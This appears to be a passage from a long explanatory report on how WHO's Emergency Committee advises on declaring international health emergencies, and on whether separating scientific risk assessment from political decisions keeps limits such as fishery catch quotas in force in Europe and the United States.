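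Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that both sides asked the district judge in early November to pause the lawsuit ahead of the hearing. Cook has since refused to attend, and the White House has threatened to proceed without her. The hearing is due on December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). If Trump then dismisses her again, the courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

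## Who declares an international health emergency, and does the expert committee speed the alarm?

Trump chose the officials on the committee that will advise him on dismissing Cook. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) also chooses the committee that advises on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), and may reject its advice. The conflict of interest is less direct, though. A declaration harms the Director-General far less than it harms the countries where the disease is spreading, which may lose trade and visitors when other governments close their borders.

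The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, set three criteria for an international health emergency. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria specifies a number of cases or deaths, so the decision depends heavily on judgment. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travelers, but governments do not have to follow them.

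### How WHO reaches a decision

*Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (World Health Assembly, 2024) sets out the current procedure, which starts with the affected government. The government must assess unusual outbreaks and notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing them if they might amount to an emergency. WHO may also use reports from other sources, but it must ask the government to verify them before it acts. The government bound by the rules therefore produces much of the evidence, as banks do for their supervisors. It can't hide everything, because WHO should warn other countries if the danger is serious enough and the government refuses help in assessing it.

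If the Director-General thinks an emergency exists, Article 12 requires them to consult the affected government. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee advises on whether there is an emergency, under the procedure in Article 49. The government may present its case to the committee but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The Director-General makes the final determination, so an affected country can delay the decision but cannot veto it.

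Under Article 48, the Director-General selects the committee's members from a roster of experts and decides how long they serve. Every country can choose one expert for the roster, and the committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. Members elect their own chair, but they cannot meet until the Director-General convenes them. Their main protection is that the Director-General must send their views to all countries and later make them public. A Director-General who rejects the Emergency Committee's advice therefore has to do so openly, unlike a drug company, which can keep its monitoring committee's advice confidential.

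The Director-General is not fully independent either. WHO's member states elect the Director-General and fund the organization, and WHO needs their cooperation to send staff into an outbreak.

### Nine declarations

WHO has declared nine international emergencies since the current regulations took effect in 2007.

| Emergency | First committee meeting | Advice at that meeting | Declaration | Reported spread in between |
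|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 25, 2009 | Declare | April 25, 2009 | Same day |
| Polio | April 28–29, 2014 | Declare | May 5, 2014 | Less than a week |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 6–7, 2014 | Declare | August 8, 2014 | One day |
| Zika | February 1, 2016 | Declare | February 1, 2016 | Same day |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | October 17, 2018 | Do not declare | July 17, 2019 | From about 220 cases to 2,500, with some in Uganda |
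| COVID-19 | January 22–23, 2020 | Too early, with members divided | January 30, 2020 | From about 580 cases to 7,800 |
| Mpox | June 23, 2022 | Do not declare | July 23, 2022 | From about 3,000 cases in 47 countries to 16,000 in 75 |
| Mpox, second emergency | August 14, 2024 | Declare | August 14, 2024 | Same day |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | May 19, 2026 | Agreed with the declaration | May 17, 2026 | Declared before the meeting |

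Committees also met about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever and an earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo, but WHO never declared any of them an emergency.

In five of the nine cases, the committee advised a declaration at its first meeting and the Director-General followed within a week. In the other three cases where it met first, the committee substantially delayed the alarm. But measuring delay from the first meeting makes the Director-General seem to act faster than they did, because the Director-General decides when to hold that meeting. A committee can assemble quickly. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the first one met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it.

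### Influenza and the drug companies

That first declaration was fast, but it led to the most damaging accusations against the committee. On June 11, 2009, after the committee met again, WHO moved to the highest phase of its separate pandemic scale. Some European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. The disease was milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

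WHO had kept the committee members' names secret, saying it wanted to protect them from outside influence. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized WHO's lack of transparency that month. WHO published the names when the emergency ended in August, and several members had declared ties to companies that made vaccines or flu drugs.

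In 2011, an outside review led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticized the secrecy, which had made honest advice difficult to defend. A tie to a vaccine maker would bias a member towards a false alarm, while lobbying by an affected country would push towards a missed one. A committee can therefore be independent of governments and still have ties to others who gain from its advice.

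The declaration of April 2009 was probably justified. A new virus was spreading between people in more than one country, and researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The critics had a stronger case against the vaccine contracts, in which governments had tied expensive purchases to WHO's pandemic scale. That scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how severe the illness was.

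### Two delays over Ebola

WHO published official notice of the outbreak in West Africa on March 23, 2014, when Guinea had reported 49 cases, but waited more than four months to convene a committee. By the time the committee met in August, there were about 1,700 cases in four countries. The committee took only two days to advise a declaration.

Internal documents from June 2014, which the Associated Press published the following year, help explain the wait. WHO officials had warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, might look like a hostile act to the affected countries. The experts could not correct this because nobody had consulted them. One remedy would be to let a set number of roster members demand a meeting, although this would also produce more meetings about outbreaks that turn out to be minor.

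The delay in eastern Congo happened after the committee started meeting. The committee advised against a declaration in October 2018 and again in April 2019. By its third meeting, on June 14, infected people had crossed into Uganda. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged its international spread, but still advised against a declaration, partly because it doubted that formal recommendations would improve the response. It advised declaring five weeks later, after a case in Goma, a city of about two million people.

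In June, the committee seems to have based its advice more on whether an alarm would help than on whether the criteria were met. The third criterion is only that an event *potentially* requires a coordinated response, which weakens any argument that it was unmet because international teams were already at work. If members believed that all three criteria were met but still advised against a declaration, they were exercising forbearance. About 2,500 of the epidemic's 3,500 cases came before the declaration. Nobody knows how many of them an earlier declaration would have prevented, since the response was already under way.

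### COVID-19 and the demand for a middle level

On January 22, 2020, the COVID-19 committee decided that it had too little data from China to give advice. The next day it was almost evenly divided and concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. One purpose of a declaration was to prompt countries with weak health systems to prepare, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), an account by one of the committee's 15 members. Those countries lost a week, during which confirmed cases rose to 13 times their earlier number, partly because testing increased.

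An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22. But it also found that many governments did little during February, after the declaration. An earlier declaration would therefore not necessarily have made them act a week sooner.

The committee complained in January 2020 that its choice was too "restrictive and binary". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General since 2017, who is known as Tedros, also wanted an intermediate level of alert. The amendments that countries adopted in 2024, which took effect in September 2025, instead added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency must be caused by a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

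- It is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Every pandemic emergency must first qualify as an ordinary emergency, so a committee that finds an outbreak serious but hesitates to declare an ordinary emergency has no new option. The pandemic level might still help indirectly, because a Director-General can now declare an ordinary emergency and make clear that it is not another COVID-19.

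The definition may also create new disputes. In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) point out that the definition's condition on geographical spread overlaps with the ordinary criterion on international spread. They warn that existing inconsistencies will get worse unless WHO explains how the two differ.

### Mpox and the first override

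In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it. No Director-General had gone against a committee's majority before. The nine opponents noted that few patients became severely ill and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, and they worried about stigma. The other six gave more weight to the disease's rapid spread through countries that had never had an outbreak.

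The criteria favor Tedros. They do not mention severity, and mpox had already reached 47 countries when the committee first met. WHO eventually counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths during the emergency. Someone who thinks a global alarm should be reserved for deadlier diseases could reasonably call the declaration a false alarm, but that would be an argument for changing the criteria.

Tedros had been re-elected for a second and final term two months earlier. The timing fits Maskin and Tirole's model, in which a politician who cannot be re-elected acts on conviction. It also fits the simpler explanation that Tedros had learned from COVID-19 not to wait.

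African health officials complained instead that mpox had been killing people in Africa for years without an international alarm. In Devex's *What is a public health emergency*, Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, called the charge of a double standard valid. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an agency of the African Union, has since gained its own power to declare a continental emergency. It declared one over mpox on August 13, 2024, one day before WHO's second mpox declaration.

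A second body with the power to declare an emergency makes it harder for WHO to ignore an outbreak, but two declarations with different criteria can confuse governments. It is unclear whether the African declaration made WHO act sooner, because Tedros had already announced, a week before WHO's declaration, that he would convene a committee.

### Three criteria, many readings

Arguments about whether a committee was right are hard to settle because committees have applied the same criteria differently. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined the 66 statements WHO issued after committee meetings on nine events up to early 2020. It recorded which criteria each committee mentioned and how the committee justified its advice. Hemmat and colleagues extended the work to 101 statements, ending in November 2023. The table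 shows some of the inconsistencies the two studies found.

| Consideration | Supported an emergency | Did not lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of the disease | Influenza 2009, Zika | MERS, COVID-19 at the first meeting |
| Spread between people | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 at the first meeting |
| Risk to other countries | Polio, Ebola in West Africa | Yellow fever, Ebola in eastern Congo in June 2019 |
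| The coming pilgrimage to Mecca | Polio, as a reason to continue the emergency | MERS |

WHO declared an emergency over Zika although the first Zika statement did not mention a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee advised against declaring one, even after finding both a risk to other countries and a need for more international support.

The two research teams even disagree about the influenza statement of April 2009. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the committee had found all three criteria met, while Hemmat and colleagues found that the statement did not explicitly call the event extraordinary. The earliest statement in their sample was only 217 words long, which left room for interpretation.

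The committees may have judged more consistently than their statements suggest. Both teams read only what WHO published, and members may have given better reasons in private. Diseases also differ in ways that could justify different decisions. MERS, for example, spread mainly in hospitals. But a country that thinks a committee has treated it unfairly cannot check without knowing the committee's reasons.

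WHO's explanations have improved. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria in substance. Mullen and colleagues want committees to address each criterion with evidence and to include lawyers who know the regulations. Hemmat and colleagues want WHO to adopt a standard interpretation of the criteria. In the 2024 amendments, member states asked the Director-General to develop and regularly review an approach to assessing risk. This approach could provide that standard if WHO makes it specific enough.

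### Four explanations for a late alarm

Committee members' caution explains some delays. Scientists are used to asking for more data, and in July 2022 most committee members were more reluctant to declare an emergency than the Director-General was. But in most of the cases in the table, the committee advised declaring at its first meeting, and in West Africa more than four months passed before any committee met.

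A second explanation is fear of travel bans. Mullen and colleagues report that recent committees seemed reluctant to advise a declaration because governments might respond with restrictions that hurt the affected country and hinder aid. Even a correct declaration can cause this harm, so fear of it raises the threshold for declaring an emergency, just as a bank regulator's fear for its reputation raises the threshold for intervening. The same fear can also make governments slower to report an outbreak.

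Mullen and colleagues argue that the regulations give committees no authority to weigh such political effects, and that WHO should deal with harmful bans separately. Article 12 does tell the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic, but the checklist that governments use to decide whether to notify WHO treats a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason to report. It would be odd if the same risk later justified not declaring an emergency. Still, a committee that ignored the likely bans might follow the regulations and leave the affected country worse off.

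Affected countries can put pressure on WHO without making threats, because WHO depends on their governments for data and access. The West African documents show officials worrying about this dependence long before a committee met. The evidence about the committees themselves is weaker because they deliberate in private. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether China's presentation in January 2020 changed any member's mind.

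The lack of an intermediate alert level may explain the split over COVID-19, but the criteria for declaring an emergency are already fairly easy to meet. They require only a risk to other countries and a potential need for coordination. Committees made the decision harder by treating the declaration as a last resort. An intermediate alert might have given some warning a week earlier, but a cautious committee could also choose it when a full emergency declaration was justified.

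Concern for relations with the affected countries best explains the delay in West Africa, while committee caution explains more of the later delays. Fear of travel bans would remain even if WHO replaced or dropped the committee, because WHO does not control the governments that impose them.

### Declaring first and consulting afterwards

On May 17, 2026, Tedros declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Ebola disease without first convening a committee. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said that no Director-General had done this before, and cited the need for urgent action. The Congolese government had announced the outbreak on May 15, according to EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly*. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda before making the declaration.

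WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out Tedros's reasons under each criterion. Ituri province in Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than doctors had detected. Two travelers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had also tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, so the disease had already crossed a border and many more people were probably infected. Tedros found that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

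The committee met on May 19 and agreed with both findings. Temporary recommendations followed on May 22 and appear in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The legal power to declare an emergency before consulting the committee seems to predate the 2024 amendments, though some observers linked this speed to them. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks the changes to the regulations, shows only minor wording changes in the paragraph on consulting the affected country. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that, under this paragraph, the Director-General reaches agreement with the country and then asks the committee about recommendations. Directors-General had consulted the committee first by custom.

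However, Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider in making a determination, and Tedros could not consider advice that did not yet exist. The most natural reading that reconciles the two provisions is that the Director-General must consider the advice if there is any, but a stricter reader could object.

The shortcut also requires the agreement of the affected countries. If Congo or Uganda had still disagreed after 48 hours, Tedros would have needed the committee's views before making a final determination. The regulations therefore require the outside experts' advice before a declaration only when a government resists it. This is sensible, because a government that accepts the drawbacks of a declaration has little reason to exaggerate the danger, unless it hopes to attract aid.

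Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved only about two days, and a teleconference might have reduced even that. Declaring first also weakened the committee's independence, because members who disagreed on May 19 would have had to contradict the Director-General publicly during an outbreak. Their agreement is therefore less informative than the same advice would have been before the declaration, although the evidence for an emergency was strong. Late detection was a bigger problem. Tedros said the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and by May 20 there were almost 600 suspected cases.

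WHO advised governments on May 17 not to close borders or restrict travel, and its recommendations of May 22 did not support suspending flights or refusing entry to travelers from the affected countries. Within days of the declaration, the United States still barred travelers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days. WHO had not listed South Sudan among the countries with detected cases. Under the regulations, governments may take stricter measures than WHO advises only if they can justify them on health grounds, but WHO can do little more than ask a government to reconsider.

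By the second committee meeting, on August 18, Uganda had gone a month without a new case, but the committee found the epidemic's rapid growth in Congo of "grave concern" (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). Tedros continued the emergency and again found that it was not a pandemic emergency. By the third meeting, on November 17, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but none in recent weeks. The next day, Tedros accepted the committee's advice to continue the emergency. A week later, he issued new recommendations that called for faster vaccine and treatment trials (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)).

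WHO declared this emergency within two days of the government's announcement, but took more than 11 months to declare one over the 2018–2020 epidemic in eastern Congo. Even so, the current epidemic is already more than three times as large as the earlier one. The difference in size doesn't show that the fast declaration failed, because health workers had an effective vaccine in the earlier epidemic. This time, fighting has also blocked access to patients, and the United States had cut much of the health aid that helped to detect outbreaks.

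## Does separating scientific judgment from political decision keep limits in force?

When WHO's committee advised against declaring an Ebola emergency in June 2019, it seems to have combined the question of how dangerous the outbreak was with the question of whether a declaration would help. Food and chemical regulators try to keep such questions separate. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk management means deciding what to do about it. If scientists publish their risk assessment, a minister who wants to allow a risky product has to defend that choice openly, and gains less by persuading a scientist to call the product safe.

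The division became standard after a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book, in 1983. The Red Book splits risk assessment into four steps. Suppose a solvent is leaking into a city's drinking water. Scientists first establish that it causes tumours in animals (hazard identification). They estimate that a person who swallows one milligram a day for life has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from it (dose-response assessment), and find that two million residents each swallow a tenth of a milligram a day (exposure assessment). If the risk is proportional to the dose, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting cancer from the solvent, so they expect about 20 cases (risk characterization). In risk management, officials then decide whether 20 cases over a lifetime justify a new filtration plant.

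The Red Book committee advised against moving all risk assessments to a separate institution. It asked agencies to keep assessing risks distinct from deciding what to do about them, and to write guidelines on how their scientists should fill gaps in the evidence.

Europe created a separate institution after bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British herds. One British ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and the safety of its products. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in people. The disease later killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had believed the risk was remote and had not lied,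 but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

The European Union founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002. EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. In 2023, for example, EFSA found no critical area of concern about the weedkiller glyphosate. Governments twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewing its approval, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. Governments that disliked EFSA's finding could vote against renewal or abstain, but they could not edit the opinion.

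### Values inside the science

The Red Book committee itself listed about 50 points at which scientists must choose between assumptions that the evidence does not settle. In the solvent example, harm might fall in proportion to the dose, which gives 20 cases, or there might be no harm below some safe level, which gives zero. Animal tests at high doses can't show which assumption is right. A scientist who assumes proportional harm "to be safe" has made a decision about how much the public should spend to guard against the risk.

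The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge the evidence strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The 17% threshold in the factory example depends on treating a missed danger as five times as bad as a false alarm.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let somebody else accept or reject the hypothesis. That helps a good deal, but it doesn't remove every value judgment. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists make some of these judgments long before anyone calculates a probability. For example, pathologists studying the chemical dioxin had to decide whether a borderline slide of rat liver showed a tumour.

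A more practical answer is to have politicians choose the burden of proof in advance. European scientists treat a catch as precautionary if it leaves at most a 5% chance of the breeding stock falling below a critical level. The 5% figure is a value judgment that biology cannot settle. In 2000, after the US government set a summer flounder quota with only an 18% chance of meeting its own conservation target, a federal appeals court required at least a 50% chance. American fishery councils now choose how much risk to accept within that limit, and scientists calculate the corresponding catch. The scientists still make many small value judgments, but the record shows who made the largest one.

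### Europe's ministers and the advised catch

Fisheries are the best test of whether the separation works, because the advice and the decision are both given in tonnes. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises how much of each stock fleets can catch. The European Commission then proposes a limit, and national fisheries ministers set a legally binding total allowable catch.

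Each country holds a roughly fixed share of each limit, so a minister who wants more fish for the home fleet usually has to raise the limit for everyone. Gummer, whose ministry was also responsible for fisheries, said the arguments "are not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country" (quoted in Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, *Landing the blame*, 2016).

How far ministers exceed the advice depends partly on how the excess is measured. Suppose ICES advises 100,000 tonnes for a large stock and 1,000 tonnes for a small one, and ministers allow 105,000 and 2,000. They have exceeded the advice in 100% of cases, by an average of 52.5% (5% for the large stock and 100% for the small one). But the extra 6,000 tonnes are only 6% of the advised total. The main studies also cover different stocks and years.

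*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) followed 11 stocks. Carpenter and colleagues covered far more, including about 1,500 limits that they could compare with scientific advice. They added up the tonnes by which limits exceeded the advice and counted any limit below it as zero excess, so caution on one stock could not offset excess on another. *Taking stock 2024*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth (2024), continues the record after Britain left the EU. The usual source for the limits that Britain negotiates is an annual report by the government's marine science agency, most recently *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026).

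| Source | Limits covered | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Leary and colleagues | 11 stocks, 1987–2011 | Decisions above advice | 68% |
| | | Average excess over advice | 33% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | About 1,500 EU limits, 2001–2015 | Limits above advice | About 70% |
| | | Excess tonnes as a share of advised tonnes | 20% |
| ClientEarth | Selected EU and EU–UK limits | Limits above advice | 48% in 2020, 24% in 2024 |
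| Gilmour and Bell | 79 limits negotiated by the UK for 2026 | Limits that fail a two-stage test | 58% |

In Carpenter and colleagues' sample, the excess over scientific advice fell from 33% of the advised tonnage in 2001 to 7% in 2015, although ministers still exceeded the advice for about seven limits in ten. ClientEarth's figures suggest that they later began to exceed it less often as well.

Ministers seem to have been softening the advised cuts. Countries whose fleets faced larger advised cuts generally received limits further above the advice. Spain and Portugal, whose fleets faced the largest cuts, received limits 37% above the advice, while Finland, for which the advice allowed an increase on average, received limits 10% above it.

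The limits that still exceed scientific advice are concentrated in stocks that fleets catch by accident. In 2024, according to ClientEarth, 46% of limits for these bycatch stocks exceeded the advice, compared with 9% for target stocks. Ministers have a reasonable excuse, because if scientists advise a zero catch of cod and boats fishing for haddock can't avoid cod, a zero limit closes the haddock fishery too. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this argument in January 2024, when it upheld limits that ministers had set above zero for several depleted stocks. As a result, the stocks that most need protection are the most likely to have limits above the scientific advice.

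Setting limits that match the scientific advice can also fail to protect the fish. ClientEarth notes that governments have removed some limits altogether, and those can no longer be counted as exceeding the advice. Since 2019 ministers have set limits on the assumption that boats land everything they catch, but many boats apparently still throw fish overboard without reporting it, which pushes the real catch above the advised level.

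### What Britain's 58% means

The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, reads the British figure as the share of limits that ministers set above scientific advice. Gilmour and Bell's test is stricter. A limit fails at the first stage if it exceeds the advice. A limit that passes can still fail at the second stage if it covers a different area of sea from the stock that scientists assessed. It can fail there because total international catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the past three years, or because countries have not agreed how to share the catch.

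Three limits for ling went from pass to fail in 2026 for the first of these reasons, although negotiators had set them in line with the advice. Blue whiting failed for the second, which can happen even when no country disputes the science. The countries that fish it agree on a total, but each then declares its own share, and the shares add up to more than the total.

The UK government told Parliament that it had gone above the headline advice for 18 stocks in its talks with the EU. That count leaves out negotiations with other countries, so it is not directly comparable with the 46 failures among the 79 limits. The 58% failure rate is therefore a fair measure of how often the system as a whole fails to hold catches to the advice, but not of how often British ministers overrule scientists. The number of limits that passed rose from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31.

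### A regulator that departs from advice in both directions

An agency that is free to reject expert advice doesn't always make laxer decisions than its advisers recommend. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on some new drugs before it decides. These committees usually meet in public, unlike those that monitor a trial in progress. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross reported in 2019 that the agency disagreed with 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in about three quarters of those cases.

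A later study, published by Joseph Daval and colleagues in 2023, points the other way. The agency approved drugs after 97% of favourable votes held from 2010 to 2021, but withheld approval after only 67% of unfavourable ones. The researchers counted approvals up to November 2022, so if the agency first refused a drug after a favourable vote but approved it by then, that would count as agreement. This may explain part of the difference between the studies. In both, the agency usually followed the vote, but it sometimes approved drugs after unfavourable votes and withheld approval after favourable ones.

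Fisheries ministers have a much more one-sided incentive than drug officials, because fishers feel a cut in their catch at once and the benefit of a larger stock comes years later. Drug officials face blame for approving a harmful drug, but also pressure from patients and companies to approve a promising one. They also have their own scientists, who have studied the trial data. This can still go wrong, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten committee members voted against accepting the main trial as sufficient evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favor. The agency approved it the following June, and three committee members resigned. An official who dislikes a committee's advice can also replace its members, as the US health secretary did with the government's vaccine advisers in 2025.

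### A ceiling that councils may not exceed

In the United States, eight regional councils propose catch limits to the federal government, and many council members have ties to commercial or recreational fishing. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2006, the councils, unlike European ministers, may not exceed the level that their scientific committees recommend.

Suppose scientists estimate that catching more than 1,000 tonnes of a stock in a year would be overfishing. The committee lowers the figure to 850 tonnes because the estimate is uncertain. The council may then choose any limit up to 850 tonnes, and might choose 800 to allow for late reports from boats. If the fleet exceeds the limit, managers must respond, for example with a shorter season.

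| Year | Stocks of known status | Subject to overfishing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 244 | 41 | 17% |
| 2017 | 317 | 30 | 9% |
| 2024 | 372 | 23 | 6% |

The 2007 count comes from that year's federal report to Congress, and the later counts come from New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) and NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*. The overfishing list reached a record low in 2023, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), and grew slightly in 2024. About 91% of stocks stayed within their annual catch limits that year.

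The improvement is real, but the binding ceiling does not explain all of it. In 1996, Congress had already ordered councils to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks. The share also falls whenever the government adds healthy stocks to the count, as it did in 2024, when all ten first-time status determinations were favourable. And Europe improved without a binding ceiling. *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, 2025) reports that the share of stocks in the EU's Atlantic waters that fleets were fishing too hard fell from just under 75% in 2004 to almost 20% in 2023. Large gains were easier for Europe because it started with a much higher share, and its share is still higher than that of the United States.

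Councils appoint the members of their own scientific committees, so pressure once directed at the catch limit might now be directed at the scientists. Systematic evidence is scarce, but fishers and politicians have begun to contest the scientists' estimates. Congress paid for an independent count of red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico, which at first put the population at about three times the official estimate. In 2021 the council's scientific committee raised its overfishing limit by about two thirds but recommended a catch only slightly higher than before. In this case the pressure led to new evidence, and the scientists did not simply give in to the pressure.

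### Going around the ceiling

In 2026 the federal government itself tried to get around a catch limit for red snapper, this time in the Atlantic. On May 1 it gave four southeastern states "exempted fishing permits", officially to test new ways of collecting data. WLRN's *Fishermen prepared for the longest red snapper season in recent memory* (2026) describes the recreational season the permits would have opened as the longest in years. The annual limit for recreational fishers was 22,797 fish, according to the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, cited in Saving Seafood (2026). Earthjustice, which represented the group in court, said Florida's permit alone could let anglers exceed the limit twentyfold.

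Commercial fishers sued four days later. In Southeastern Fisheries Association's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argued that nothing in the law lets the government waive a catch limit in this way, and that overfishing by anglers would leave them with tiny quotas for more years. On May 21 a federal judge halted fishing under the permits. The government withdrew them in June, and three of the states applied again in July. The government then issued new permits with different harvest levels and seasons to reduce the risk of overfishing, according to NOAA Fisheries' *South Atlantic Red Snapper State Data Collection and Management Exempted Fishing Permits* (2026).

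The ceiling held because someone with a stake in it could go to court and get a ruling within 16 days. The rule bound the plaintiffs too, but they stood to lose if others broke it. European ministers can usually set catch limits above ICES's advice without exceeding their legal powers, so a rival fleet has far fewer grounds to sue.

A binding limit still covers only what the rule counts. Many red snapper die after anglers throw them back, and commercial fishers and fish buyers argued in a separate case that a limit without a cap on these deaths could allow overfishing. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Red Snapper Management Plan* reports that a federal appeals court rejected the claim. Somebody also has to enforce the limit on time. In 2025, the federal agency was late issuing the rules to close one fishery, and boats kept fishing a long-depleted stock at an unsustainable rate for nearly a month,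 according to Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025).

The councils' legal position has weakened. Another appeals court agreed that a regional council's structure violates the constitutional rules on appointing officials, though it left a reduced catch limit for gag grouper in force (Law360's *11th Circ. Won't Toss Grouper Catch Limit Over Council Defect*).

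### When the advice itself is too high

Neither the European nor the American arrangement helps much if scientists overestimate the number of fish. Scientists can't count a stock directly, so they estimate it with models of catches, growth and deaths. The most recent year is the hardest to estimate, because later catches have not yet shown how many young fish survived.

In a hypothetical case, a depleted stock stays at 100,000 tonnes. Each assessment overestimates the latest year's stock by 20% and the previous year's by 10%, but gets earlier years right.

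| Assessment made in | Estimate for 2021 | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 120,000 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 120,000 |

Each assessment shows a recovery, but the next one postpones it by a year. Suppose the fleet can safely take a fifth of a stock of 100,000 tonnes, but scientists estimate the stock at 120,000. They then advise a catch of 24,000 tonnes, when the right catch is 20,000. European ministers who add 20% to the advice allow 28,800 tonnes, which is 44% too much, but a study that compares the limit with the advice records an excess of only 20%. An American council that adopts the advice follows the rule and still allows a catch 20% too high.

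Such "phantom recoveries" occur in practice. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared earlier estimates for 230 stocks worldwide with the newest estimates for the same years. The earlier estimates of stock size, relative to its historical peak, were 11.5% higher on average. For collapsed stocks, they were about twice as high as estimates made with 14 years of hindsight, but for the healthiest stocks they were too low.

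The newest estimate may also be wrong. If scientists have just revised a stock's estimate downward, that stock is more likely to be classed as depleted, which would exaggerate the pattern. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified the stocks by their condition five years earlier, so this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

In 2025 the fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and colleagues proposed a new European institution to deal with both problems. It would calculate the highest sustainable catch for every stock, taking the wider ecosystem into account, and ministers could not set limits above it. Froese wants the institution to be as independent as a central bank. *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), published by his research centre, GEOMAR, explains the proposal. In the western Baltic, ICES repeatedly predicted more fish than there turned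 out to be, the Commission often proposed still higher limits, and ministers usually approved or raised them. In some years the limit exceeded the number of fish in the water. The researchers blame national demands for larger catches at every stage, and note that most scientists in ICES's working groups come from national fisheries institutes.

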